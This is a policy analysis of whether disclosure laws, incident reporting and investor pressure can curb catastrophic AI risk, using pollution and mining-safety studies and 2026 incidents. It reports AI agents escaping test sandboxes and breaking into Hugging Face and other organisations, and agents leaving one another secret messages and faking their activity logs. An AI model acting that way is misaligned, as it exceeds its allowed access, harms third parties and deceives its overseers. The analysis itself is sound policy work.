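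The carbon study is closer to catastrophic AI risk in one respect, because climate change has victims all over the world. Since 2013, listed British companies have had to disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. A European register already published the emissions of individual factories and other large sites, but to find a company's total, a reader had to work out which sites it owned and add up their emissions.

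Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, added up the emissions of 24 British companies and 104 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. After Britain's carbon disclosure rule took effect, the British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. External verifiers checked the emissions figures both before and after the rule, which makes them more reliable than those in the Toxics Release Inventory.

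The effect seems to have been temporary, though. The British companies kept their emissions down for about two years, and then the two groups converged again. With only 24 companies under the rule, the estimate is also sensitive to how the researchers set up the comparison. An earlier version of the paper gave a reduction of 14 to 18 percent. The study counts only emissions from a company's own sites, so a company that closed its own generator and bought electricity instead would appear to have cut its emissions. These companies were also already paying for their emissions under the EU's carbon-trading system, so the study shows what disclosure might add to a price on harm rather than what it can do without one.

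Downar and colleagues admit that it is less clear who would put pressure on a company over global pollution. A town can campaign against a factory that pollutes its river, but it gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the factory emits less carbon.

Other studies of similar rules also mostly found reductions. Downar and colleagues describe a study by Grewal that found larger cuts among British companies under the same mandate, especially those with high previous emissions. They also cite research on China, where waste water and sulphur dioxide pollution fell in cities whose companies had to publish social-responsibility reports, although those companies became less profitable. Tomar studied a US rule that made large facilities report greenhouse gases and concluded that emissions fell mainly because companies learned by comparing themselves with one another. Such learning needs no outside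 pressure, and AI developers could benefit from it too. But it works best for measures that companies would want anyway, such as using less fuel, and does much less for measures that only protect strangers.

### What the successful cases had in common

Disclosure seems to have worked best when the harm was measurable, frequent and traceable to a company, and when the victims knew they were victims and had somewhere to complain. Catastrophic AI risk does not fully meet any of these conditions.

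| | Can anyone measure the harm? | How often does it happen? | Can people trace it to one company? | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Partly, from plants' own reports | All the time | Usually to a plant | Neighbours |
| Fracking pollution | Yes, from river monitoring | Often | To nearby wells, but rarely to one operator | Neighbours and local groups |
| Mine injuries | Yes, from injury records | Often | Yes | Miners and their families |
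| Carbon emissions | Yes, from verified reports | All the time | Emissions yes, damage no | Nobody in particular |
| Catastrophic AI risk | No, only rough estimates | Never so far | Perhaps, but only afterwards | Nobody in particular |

Four cases are too few to show which conditions are essential, especially because researchers tend to study harms that somebody has measured. The fracking case shows that companies can improve even when nobody can trace pollution to a particular operator. The carbon study may show that disclosure can work for a while without identifiable victims. It is reasonable to expect less from disclosure when more of the conditions are missing, but not to conclude that it must fail.

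Frequency matters partly because people can't react to a number that never changes. An annual count of AI catastrophes would be zero every year until the first one happened. Suppose a disclosure law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would rise from 82 to 90 percent. That would be a large benefit, but after 20 years without a catastrophe, nobody could tell whether the law had made a difference.

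Harm from AI is also harder to trace than pollution. A factory stays in one place, while a criminal who attacks a hospital may use several developers' models and leave no record of which one helped. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never find out whether AI played a part. Even if they did, the information would come too late to create the gradual pressure that fracking operators faced.

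The biggest problem for public pressure may be that the victims of an AI disaster can't be identified in advance. People near a fracking well know they live near it and which operator to complain to. A hospital doesn't know that it will be attacked, and the people who might die in a pandemic include nearly everyone, so no group has a much stronger reason than any other to start a campaign. People could still act as voters without knowing which of them would be harmed.

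### Near misses and capability tests

Since nobody can count AI catastrophes, a government could count near misses instead, and mining already has something similar. A mine's owner can receive an imminent danger order for a hazard that could kill people, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and share prices fell slightly on average when owners announced one. Citations also give early warning because they record violations of safety rules, not just injuries.

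California's short list of reportable incidents leaves out most near misses, and the state's annual report will not name the developers. Leaving out names would make it hard to repeat what happened in the other industries, since the investors Konar and Cohen studied had to know which companies were polluting before they could sell their shares. Publishing names soon after an incident would put more pressure on developers, provided they had first fixed any weakness that an attacker could exploit.

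Naming companies could also punish those that monitor their AI agents most thoroughly. Suppose one developer monitors all of its agents and reports 20 near misses, while another monitors a tenth of its agents and reports five. If the second developer's unmonitored agents behave the same way as its monitored ones, that developer has had about 50 near misses, but it looks four times safer than the first. The mining study avoids a similar problem by dividing citations by hours of inspection. An AI regulator could ask for near misses per hour of monitored activity, although these rates would be comparable only if developers agreed on what counts as a near miss.

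Tests for dangerous capabilities meet more of the conditions. A tester can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network, repeat the test for every new model and say which developer made it, all before anyone gets hurt. But if developers run the tests themselves, the results have much the same weakness as the Toxics Release Inventory, because a developer can get a reassuring score by not trying very hard to bring out what the model can do. Independent testers would be more like the river-monitoring stations in the fracking study.

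No driller wants salt in a river, but an AI developer may well want its model to score high on a test of finding weaknesses in software, because customers will pay for that ability. Public pressure to lower the score would push the developer to make a worse product. It would make more sense to publish how often testers get past a model's safeguards, since a developer can reduce that number and keep most of what its customers want.

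In the mines, citations and injuries fell by similar amounts, which is some reason to think that fewer citations meant safer mines. Nobody can check either substitute against AI catastrophes in this way. If near misses halved, the risk of a catastrophe might also have halved, or it might have stayed the same while models got better at hiding what they were doing.

### Routine injuries and rare disasters

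Even the mining evidence is about routine harm. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) report in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* that accident rates in American underground coal mines have dropped since 2000. But Christensen and colleagues note that the same researchers counted five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014. The last, Upper Big Branch, happened when inspection records had been online for ten years.

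The financial-reporting rule might have made disasters less likely, but we can't tell from the study. If the rule cut the risk of a disaster at every mine by 13 percent, the same percentage as for injuries, the expected number of disasters over 15 years would fall from 5 to 4.35. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and the study has only about three years of data from after the rule.

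Disasters also may not become rarer when injuries do. Guardrails and better boots prevent many of the injuries that keep miners off work for a week, but they don't prevent gas explosions. A company that wants a better injury record will probably start with the cheapest ways to reduce injuries. Sometimes the same precaution prevents both kinds of harm. A driller that handles its wastewater more carefully, for example, should have fewer large spills as well as fewer small ones. Closer monitoring of what AI agents do may be a similar precaution for AI developers. But fixing the faults that cause most everyday incidents might do very little to stop someone from using a model to design a virus.

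A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a large reduction in minor harms. Suppose a developer's minor AI incidents cost outsiders $1 billion a year, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost them $1 trillion. If disclosure led the developer to cut the cost of minor incidents by 13 percent, outsiders would save $130 million a year. But if the developer did this by moving staff away from work on catastrophic risk, and the chance of a catastrophe rose from 1 percent to 1.013 percent, outsiders' expected losses from catastrophe would rise by the same $130 million a year, while the published figures would still show a 13 percent improvement.

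## Public pressure on AI developers

Public pressure protects third parties only if a developer reports a danger, outsiders understand it, enough of them organise, and the developer or a legislature then responds. If each step had a 70 percent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only 24 percent of the time. A disclosure law acts directly on only the reporting step, although a clear and detailed report also makes the other steps easier.

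In 2026, AI agents taking tests broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to those tests, so we can now see how each step went. Because none of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, they are evidence about how people react to a warning, and only indirectly about catastrophes.

### The case for telling the public

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) made the most careful case for this route before SB 53 became law. Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work. The report took no position on any bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) describes the group's work as the basis for SB 53.

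AI companies have not settled on what they should publish about their models, and Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas". Experts also disagree about how likely the worst harms are. A government that waited for proof might get it only after the harm had happened, and some of that harm could be irreversible. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend rules that produce evidence as the technology develops. They count simulations and adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence, alongside past accidents.

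Their motto is "trust but verify". Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, and the law would protect the outside evaluators who checked it and the employees who reported problems. Existing regulators would use reports of harm after release to see where to act, and legislators would use them to see where nobody had the power to act. Most of the public would never have to read a safety framework, as long as a few evaluators, employees and officials did and had some way to raise the alarm.

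SB 53 adopted the publication requirements, the incident reporting and some of the employee protections, but left out most of the verification. Illinois's yearly audits come closer to what Bommasani and colleagues describe.

Disclosure laws are also easier to pass than stricter ones. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) gives the example of police use of facial recognition. Legislators can ban the technology only if most of them think it does more harm than good, but they can require police to disclose its use if most agree that the public ought to know. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone might still agree that a company should disclose when its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers.

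That may explain why disclosure appeals to people who dislike regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Brookings similarly describes California's approach as a bet that disclosure can supply the information later policy will need.

The public was also uneasy about AI well before the incidents of 2026. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. But the worries included jobs, national security and social stability, and people with different worries may demand different things from developers.

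### Describing a precaution and proving that it works

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, objects that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that the precautions work. A developer may even release a model that fails the tests the developer chose. According to the essay, a law like this would have made the Chernobyl plant look supervised without preventing the disaster.

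The essay supports this with examples from other fields. Financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, environmental impact statements have not stopped environmental damage, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples don't show that disclosure had no effect, because all three problems might have been worse without it. The fracking and mining studies compared places with and without a disclosure rule and did find improvements.

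The essay makes a stronger case when it calls for proof, because nothing checks an AI developer's safety framework the way river monitoring checked on the drillers.

According to Guha and colleagues, disclosure is effective only if people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. These conditions are meant mainly for buyers and users of AI systems, but they also apply to citizens, who act on information by voting, campaigning or complaining to an official.

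Understanding is probably the easiest of these to arrange, because a few experts can do it for everybody else. Guha and colleagues credit much of the success of financial disclosure to analysts who turn long technical documents into something ordinary investors can use. A small number of watchdog groups and independent researchers do similar work for AI.

Disclosures are harder to verify. American food labels look informative, but the Food and Drug Administration gave up checking random samples of food. In 1994 congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The federal government has also struggled with its own AI disclosures. An executive order in 2020 told agencies to publish lists of how they used AI, and at most half of the agencies known to use it did so. Customs and Border Protection left face-scanning off the list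 because it did not classify the technology as AI.

Disclosure can even make people's decisions worse. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which advisers had to reveal their conflicts of interest. Some advisers then felt freer to give biased advice, while their clients felt awkward rejecting it because that would look like distrust. Similarly, after an AI developer publishes a long framework, both the developer and legislators may feel that they have done their duty.

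When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers.

The two sides of this argument overlap in both people and proposals. Six of the eleven people who wrote the paper on AI regulation later worked on the California Report, and the paper favours reporting systems for harmful events. Both works support having someone check what developers publish. The remaining disagreement is about whether a disclosure law is worth having before anyone checks those disclosures.

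### Who told the public in 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. It was still unclear at the time whether the agents had taken data from Hugging Face's customers or partners.

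Hugging Face was the first to tell the public that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI later revealed whose agents were involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) dates the two announcements to July 16 and July 21. OpenAI's disclosure mattered a great deal because people can't put pressure on a developer they can't identify.

OpenAI's announcement was voluntary in the sense that California did not require it. But the victim had already gone public, and anyone investigating the attack might have traced it to OpenAI. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence that developers will disclose bad news that nobody else is likely to discover.

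Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the break-in. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the site that it was still an open question what OpenAI knew and when.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The announcement came out of a review of its models' unexpected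 behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

| Who was affected | Whose AI | When it happened | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations | Anthropic's | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on July 30 |
| A German website | OpenAI's | May 2026 | Reuters, in September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's | July 2026 | Hugging Face, on July 16 |
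| Two US government agencies | OpenAI's | By September 2026 | OpenAI, in September |

The developer was the first to disclose in only two of these cases. Even then, if one of Anthropic's breaches happened in April, the public didn't learn of it for about three months. We also can't infer from the table how often developers keep quiet, because it would not include an incident that nobody discovered or disclosed.

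There are some signs that disclosure by one company encourages others to disclose. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED, and Meta joined them soon afterwards. This looks a little like the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which silence becomes more suspicious as others disclose. But reading about another company's incident can also prompt a company to look for its own, so the later disclosures may have come from better searches instead of a fear of looking guilty.

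### What SB 53 required, and who has enforced it

None of the summer's incidents triggered California's SB 53. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either.

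Arnold and Llerena explain why the law arguably did not apply to Hugging Face. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, and it applies only under several conditions.

- The model must have used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, but the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task.
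- It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke deception. KQED reads this exception as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the clause could still apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought this was the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

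Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and Snow spoke in early August. Later that month, the research group METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the condition about deception much easier to meet, though they don't settle whether the one about catastrophic risk is met. The Office of Emergency Services does not seem to have changed its view. It told Mission Local in September that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

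Under this rule, whether a developer must report an incident depends on whether the agents deceived anyone and how much the risk grew. This is a strange design for a warning system, because officials would need the information that reports are mainly meant to provide before they could tell whether a report was due. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or exposes a security failure.

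Even a compulsory report might have added little to OpenAI's voluntary announcement, which probably gave the public more information. The three state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary, and in California the public would not see the report. The summary does not have to cover how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether similar incidents had happened before or how quickly the developer warned the victim.

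Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents might not be, and notes that OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. So whether OpenAI had to disclose the break-in depended on the jurisdiction. A report to the AI Office also informs regulators without necessarily informing the public.

California does not seem to have brought any public enforcement case under SB 53 by the start of December 2026, but there has been at least one accusation. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. SB 53 had made such commitments legally binding the month before.

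This accusation still shows how the law might create public pressure. Outsiders compared OpenAI's published framework with what the company did and announced what they thought was a violation. But the Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, because only the state Attorney General can. Unless he acts or the press keeps asking, OpenAI can deny the accusation and carry on.

The lack of enforcement might mean that developers are obeying the law or that nobody is checking. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the incident reports are confidential and the state's first summary of them is not due until 2027, outsiders can't yet tell a year without reportable incidents from a year in which developers failed to report them.

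### What changed after the disclosures

Disclosure did not prompt everything that governments did about AI in the second half of 2026, because some of it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law on July 6, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. A federal bill on reporting dangerous AI activity dates from June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI developers before that disclosure.

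Other responses are easier to connect with the OpenAI incident. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presents the bill as a response to the incident, though legislators may have drafted some of it earlier. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September. Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards. In November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to news reports, the suit is based on state nuisance and unfair-competition law, not SB 53.

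OpenAI changed some of its practices too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping bad behaviour quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. The Press Trust of India reported that the company announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions during a training run.

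These pauses are important because they slowed the company in a race. Their cause is less clear. OpenAI had just learned that it could not reliably contain its own agents, and a sensible company might have paused for that reason even if the public had never found out. The publicity may have made the pauses longer or made OpenAI more willing to announce them. Measuring its effect would require comparing OpenAI with a similar company that had the same accident and kept it secret, but nobody can study an accident that remains secret.

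OpenAI also asked for stricter laws. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August, a month after the break-in, the company wanted California to strengthen SB 53. In September it asked Congress for national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release among the requests. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. A company under public pressure might well prefer a rule that also slows its rivals or burdens smaller competitors, but a law sought for either reason could still be useful.

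Congress has moved more slowly. Its members demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local, and it had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed on September 29.

Outsiders also had trouble understanding what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its conditions. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had handled the incident. Readers therefore learned a lot from their report about what the agents did but much less about the company's mistakes, which the public would most need to know about to demand improvements.

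Some of those who responded got important facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The break-in happened during an internal test, so a law that applied only when a developer released a model would not have prevented the break-in.

Disclosure can also hurt the companies that disclose most. When California sued OpenAI, the company complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. Attorney General Bonta referred to "80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, though this is his own figure and no court has tested it. If OpenAI found and announced many of those incidents itself, a rival might conclude that it is safer not to look. Bonta argues that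 OpenAI has disclosed too little, and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's "lack of transparency" hides the true extent of its violations. A duty to disclose that applied equally to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being honest, but only if somebody checked for unreported incidents.

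### Will the pressure last, and whom will it protect?

Public attention usually fades. The break-in stayed in the news for months partly because new disclosures appeared in August, September and October. A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe would get much less attention after several quiet years.

Pressure may not have to last long, though, if it produces something lasting, such as a law or a lawsuit. The mine-safety rule that Congress passed after the Upper Big Branch disaster was still in force when most people had forgotten the disaster. Bonta's office sued four months after OpenAI's announcement, and its lawyers will keep working on the case whether or not the public follows it. The period just after an incident is therefore very valuable, and it helps to have a workable bill ready when one happens.

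A real incident does not persuade everyone. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047 and called the dangers behind it "hypothetical". After the break-in, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and most of the others did not comment. Khanna said he preferred federal regulation, a reasonable position that the break-in does not refute. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, said the critics had been wrong. He also believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

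Although the future victims of a catastrophe can't organise, the victims of near misses can speak out. Hugging Face's chief executive described the attack on national television. But Hugging Face is a well-known AI company with its own security staff. The operators of a small website might not recognise an attack by AI agents, and if they did, few people would hear about it.

Other people can also organise on behalf of the victims. In September, three legislators who had written the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on a safe pace of development and let independent parties verify it. They proposed this in addition to legislation because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such an agreement would address the problem that a developer may fall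 behind its competitors if it slows down alone.

The developers' own staff may be the best placed to apply pressure, because they understand the systems, they already know one another, and their employers need them. James Miller argued that a company can replace an employee who quits on principle, but it would find it much harder to replace hundreds of skilled people at once. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower AI development. Because the signatories came from several companies, they could push for restraint that did not favour any one developer.

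However, the letter is weaker evidence for disclosure laws, because employees can learn about many dangers through their work, without a public report. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's announcement that month contributed to the letter, and signing it is a much smaller commitment than resigning.

Voters in one country can't represent everyone at risk either. The operators of the German website have no say in who becomes Attorney General of California, but they may still benefit from what he does, since an OpenAI test environment that agents can't escape from protects websites everywhere. Similarly, European rules that lead a developer to change how it tests all of its models can protect people in countries whose governments do nothing.

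But voters can also push developers to go faster. President Trump has resisted calls to slow down. If Americans care most about staying ahead of China, news that an American model has become much better at hacking might make them want more of that ability.

Published frameworks could still reassure people without protecting them, and some evidence suggests this has happened. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. They did this even though outsiders could compare the old promises with the new ones. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI says it takes the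 problem seriously and has been open about it.

People can hold a company to a promise only if they know about it. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's conduct, and Bonta could hardly accuse the company of misleading people about its safety if it had said nothing on the subject. A vague promise is less useful, because almost any conduct is consistent with it. SB 53 lets each developer decide how specific its promises are, and a company that expects critics to read its promises closely has good reason to promise less.

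## What investors do with disclosed catastrophic risk

Investors have more leverage over an AI developer than angry voters in another country do, because the developer can't go long without money. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal. A company in that position has to care what investors think. If investors who read about a catastrophic risk paid less for its shares or charged more for loans, it would have a reason to reduce the risk, even though most of the people in danger have never dealt with the company. Whether investors do this depends on how much of the harm would reach them.

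### What a share price can contain

A share is a claim on the profits left after a company has paid everyone else, so its price falls when investors expect the company to pay damages, lose customers, face stricter rules or close. Anthropic describes danger in these terms in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. According to an Associated Press report carried by Mint, the prospectus warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Harm to others, such as the closure of a hospital's wards, would lower the share price only through effects like these.

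Shareholders' losses from a small or medium accident can be larger than the harm itself. If an AI system injured ten people and a third of the developer's customers left, the shareholders would lose far more than the victims. BP's investors pressed the company to improve its safety after the Deepwater Horizon spill cost it billions.

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they paid for their shares, however large the accident. If a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it owes, its victims can't collect the rest from its owners. Someone who paid $1,000 for shares in a developer that did $50 trillion of damage would lose $1,000.

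Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, and is liable for all the damage.

| Damage from the accident | Expected damage | Expected loss to shareholders | Share of the damage that the price reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $15 billion | 15% |
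| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $15 billion | 3% |

If the developer revealed that the accident would do $50 trillion of damage and not $10 trillion, its share price shouldn't move at all.

Full information can make a dangerous plan more popular with shareholders. Suppose a developer would certainly be worth $1,000 billion if it were careful. If it hurried, it would have a 90 percent chance of being worth $1,200 billion and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that bankrupted it and did $3,000 billion of harm to outsiders. Hurrying is worth $1,080 billion to shareholders on average, so the share price would rise by 8 percent when they learned of the plan. After subtracting the $300 billion of expected harm to outsiders, the plan is worth only $780 billion to society.

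Lenders should be more cautious than shareholders, since they share in a company's failure but not in its success. A lender who put $100 billion into the hurried plan would want about $11 billion in extra interest to make up for the chance of losing everything. Shareholders would still come out about $70 billion ahead on average after that expense, so the developer would probably accept the higher rate and go ahead. Lenders could do more by writing safety conditions into their loans, and they have the opportunity because AI companies are borrowing heavily. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), a commentary by finance lecturer Marta Khomyn, reports that AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds by late October 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace.

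### Investors who own a bit of everything

Many large investors own a little of every listed company, rather than only the developer as assumed so far. They often do this through index funds, which buy shares in every company in an index such as the S&P 500. If an AI system shut down hospitals and power stations, such a fund would also lose money on its hospital chains, utilities and insurers. Its investors would therefore bear much of the cost that the developer can ignore.

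In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, the developer bore $80 billion of the harm, its customers $40 billion and third parties $880 billion. Suppose the customers are all listed companies, and listed companies also bear $300 billion of the third parties' losses. A fund that owned 1 percent of every listed company, including the developer, would pay 1 percent of any safety spending and suffer 1 percent of $420 billion in losses, so it would weigh the spending against $420 billion of harm. The first $1 billion of safety spending was worthwhile if at least $100 billion of harm was taken into account, so the fund would want the developer to spend it even if customers knew nothing about the risk. The fund would not want the developer to spend the further $4 billion, which was worthwhile only if at least $800 billion of harm was taken into account.

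A diversified fund also has less reason to want a race. In the example of the four developers, each kept racing towards AGI for fear of losing the prize, and their combined expected loss was $32 billion. A fund that owned all four equally wouldn't care which of them won, and would want them all to stop. Disclosure would be useful to such a fund because it might not otherwise know that the developers were racing.

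However, a diversified fund also owns the companies that profit from AI. Khomyn writes in CNA that about 44 percent of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does. If a slowdown cut those holdings' value by a tenth, the fund would lose 4.4 percent of its value. Judged on returns alone, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of losing the whole portfolio by at least 4.4 percentage points. The fund also profits from some of the danger. When a hospital pays for better protection against AI-enabled hacking, the hospital and its patients bear a cost, but the fund's cybersecurity shares go up.

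Even a fund that wanted more safety would have trouble getting it. An index fund can't sell a company's shares while the company is in the index. In Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, Evan LeFlore of the advocacy group Better Markets says that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own Anthropic within weeks of its listing, whether or not they had chosen to. He is mainly worried about a financial crash, but his point also means that these investors can't punish a developer by selling its shares.

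Investors can vote their shares or try to persuade companies to reduce the risk, but both cost money. If a fund that owned 1 percent of every company ran a campaign that saved shareholders $500 million, it would receive only $5 million, so each fund has a reason to leave the campaign to others. Fund managers that press several competing AI companies to slow development may also be sued. In 2024, Texas and other states sued three of the largest fund managers, claiming that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output.

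The argument also leaves out people who own no shares. A fund's returns depend on company profits, so the death of someone in Nigeria with no shares or pension affects them only if a listed company loses a sale or a worker as a result. The S&P 500 rose about 16 percent in 2020, although Covid-19 killed around 350,000 Americans that year. Government support for the economy explains part of the rise, but share prices were a poor guide to how bad the year had been.

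If asked, savers might choose differently and accept a smaller pension to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. At the value of life that US agencies use, that risk is equivalent to a loss of $100,000 for the average American, which is more than many savers have in shares. But managers whose clients judge them by returns have little reason to ask, so the diversified-owner argument is strongest for catastrophes that would destroy a lot of business but leave most people alive.

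### What counts as important to an investor

SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes shareholders' losses, which are what securities law mainly covers. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law to govern AI because it has required companies to report bad news for about 90 years, and courts and investors already understand it.

Strauss and colleagues base their proposal on a cyberattack rule that the SEC introduced in 2023. A listed company that suffers a material cyberattack must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, which is used for important news between regular reports. It must also describe each year how it manages such risks. Strauss and colleagues say that companies now disclose attacks faster and in a form that is easier to compare, and seem to spend more on preventing them. They propose a similar item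 for AI incidents and a yearly section on how each company manages AI, and they want the SEC to prosecute companies that mislead investors.

One study examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. The filings were mostly about deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. A small language model classified about two-thirds as positive in tone. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet each made only 9 to 14 of the filings.

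This is good evidence that investors hear little about AI safety through 8-K filings, but weaker evidence that companies are hiding something. A company must report a major contract, so good news appears in these filings automatically. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and many may have had no accident large enough for investors to care about.

Legally, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose Anthropic's agents broke into a hospital's network and did $5 million of damage. That would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Unless the break-in led to a scandal, a large lawsuit or new rules, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it was not material, however serious it was for the patients.

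Even a small chance of a catastrophe that would ruin the company can be material, because American courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. Strauss and colleagues would also count major changes to a model's safety guardrails as possible incidents. But magnitude here means the loss to the company and its investors, which stops growing once the company is ruined. A materiality rule could therefore make a developer disclose that it might cause a disaster without making it disclose how much worse the disaster would be for everyone else.

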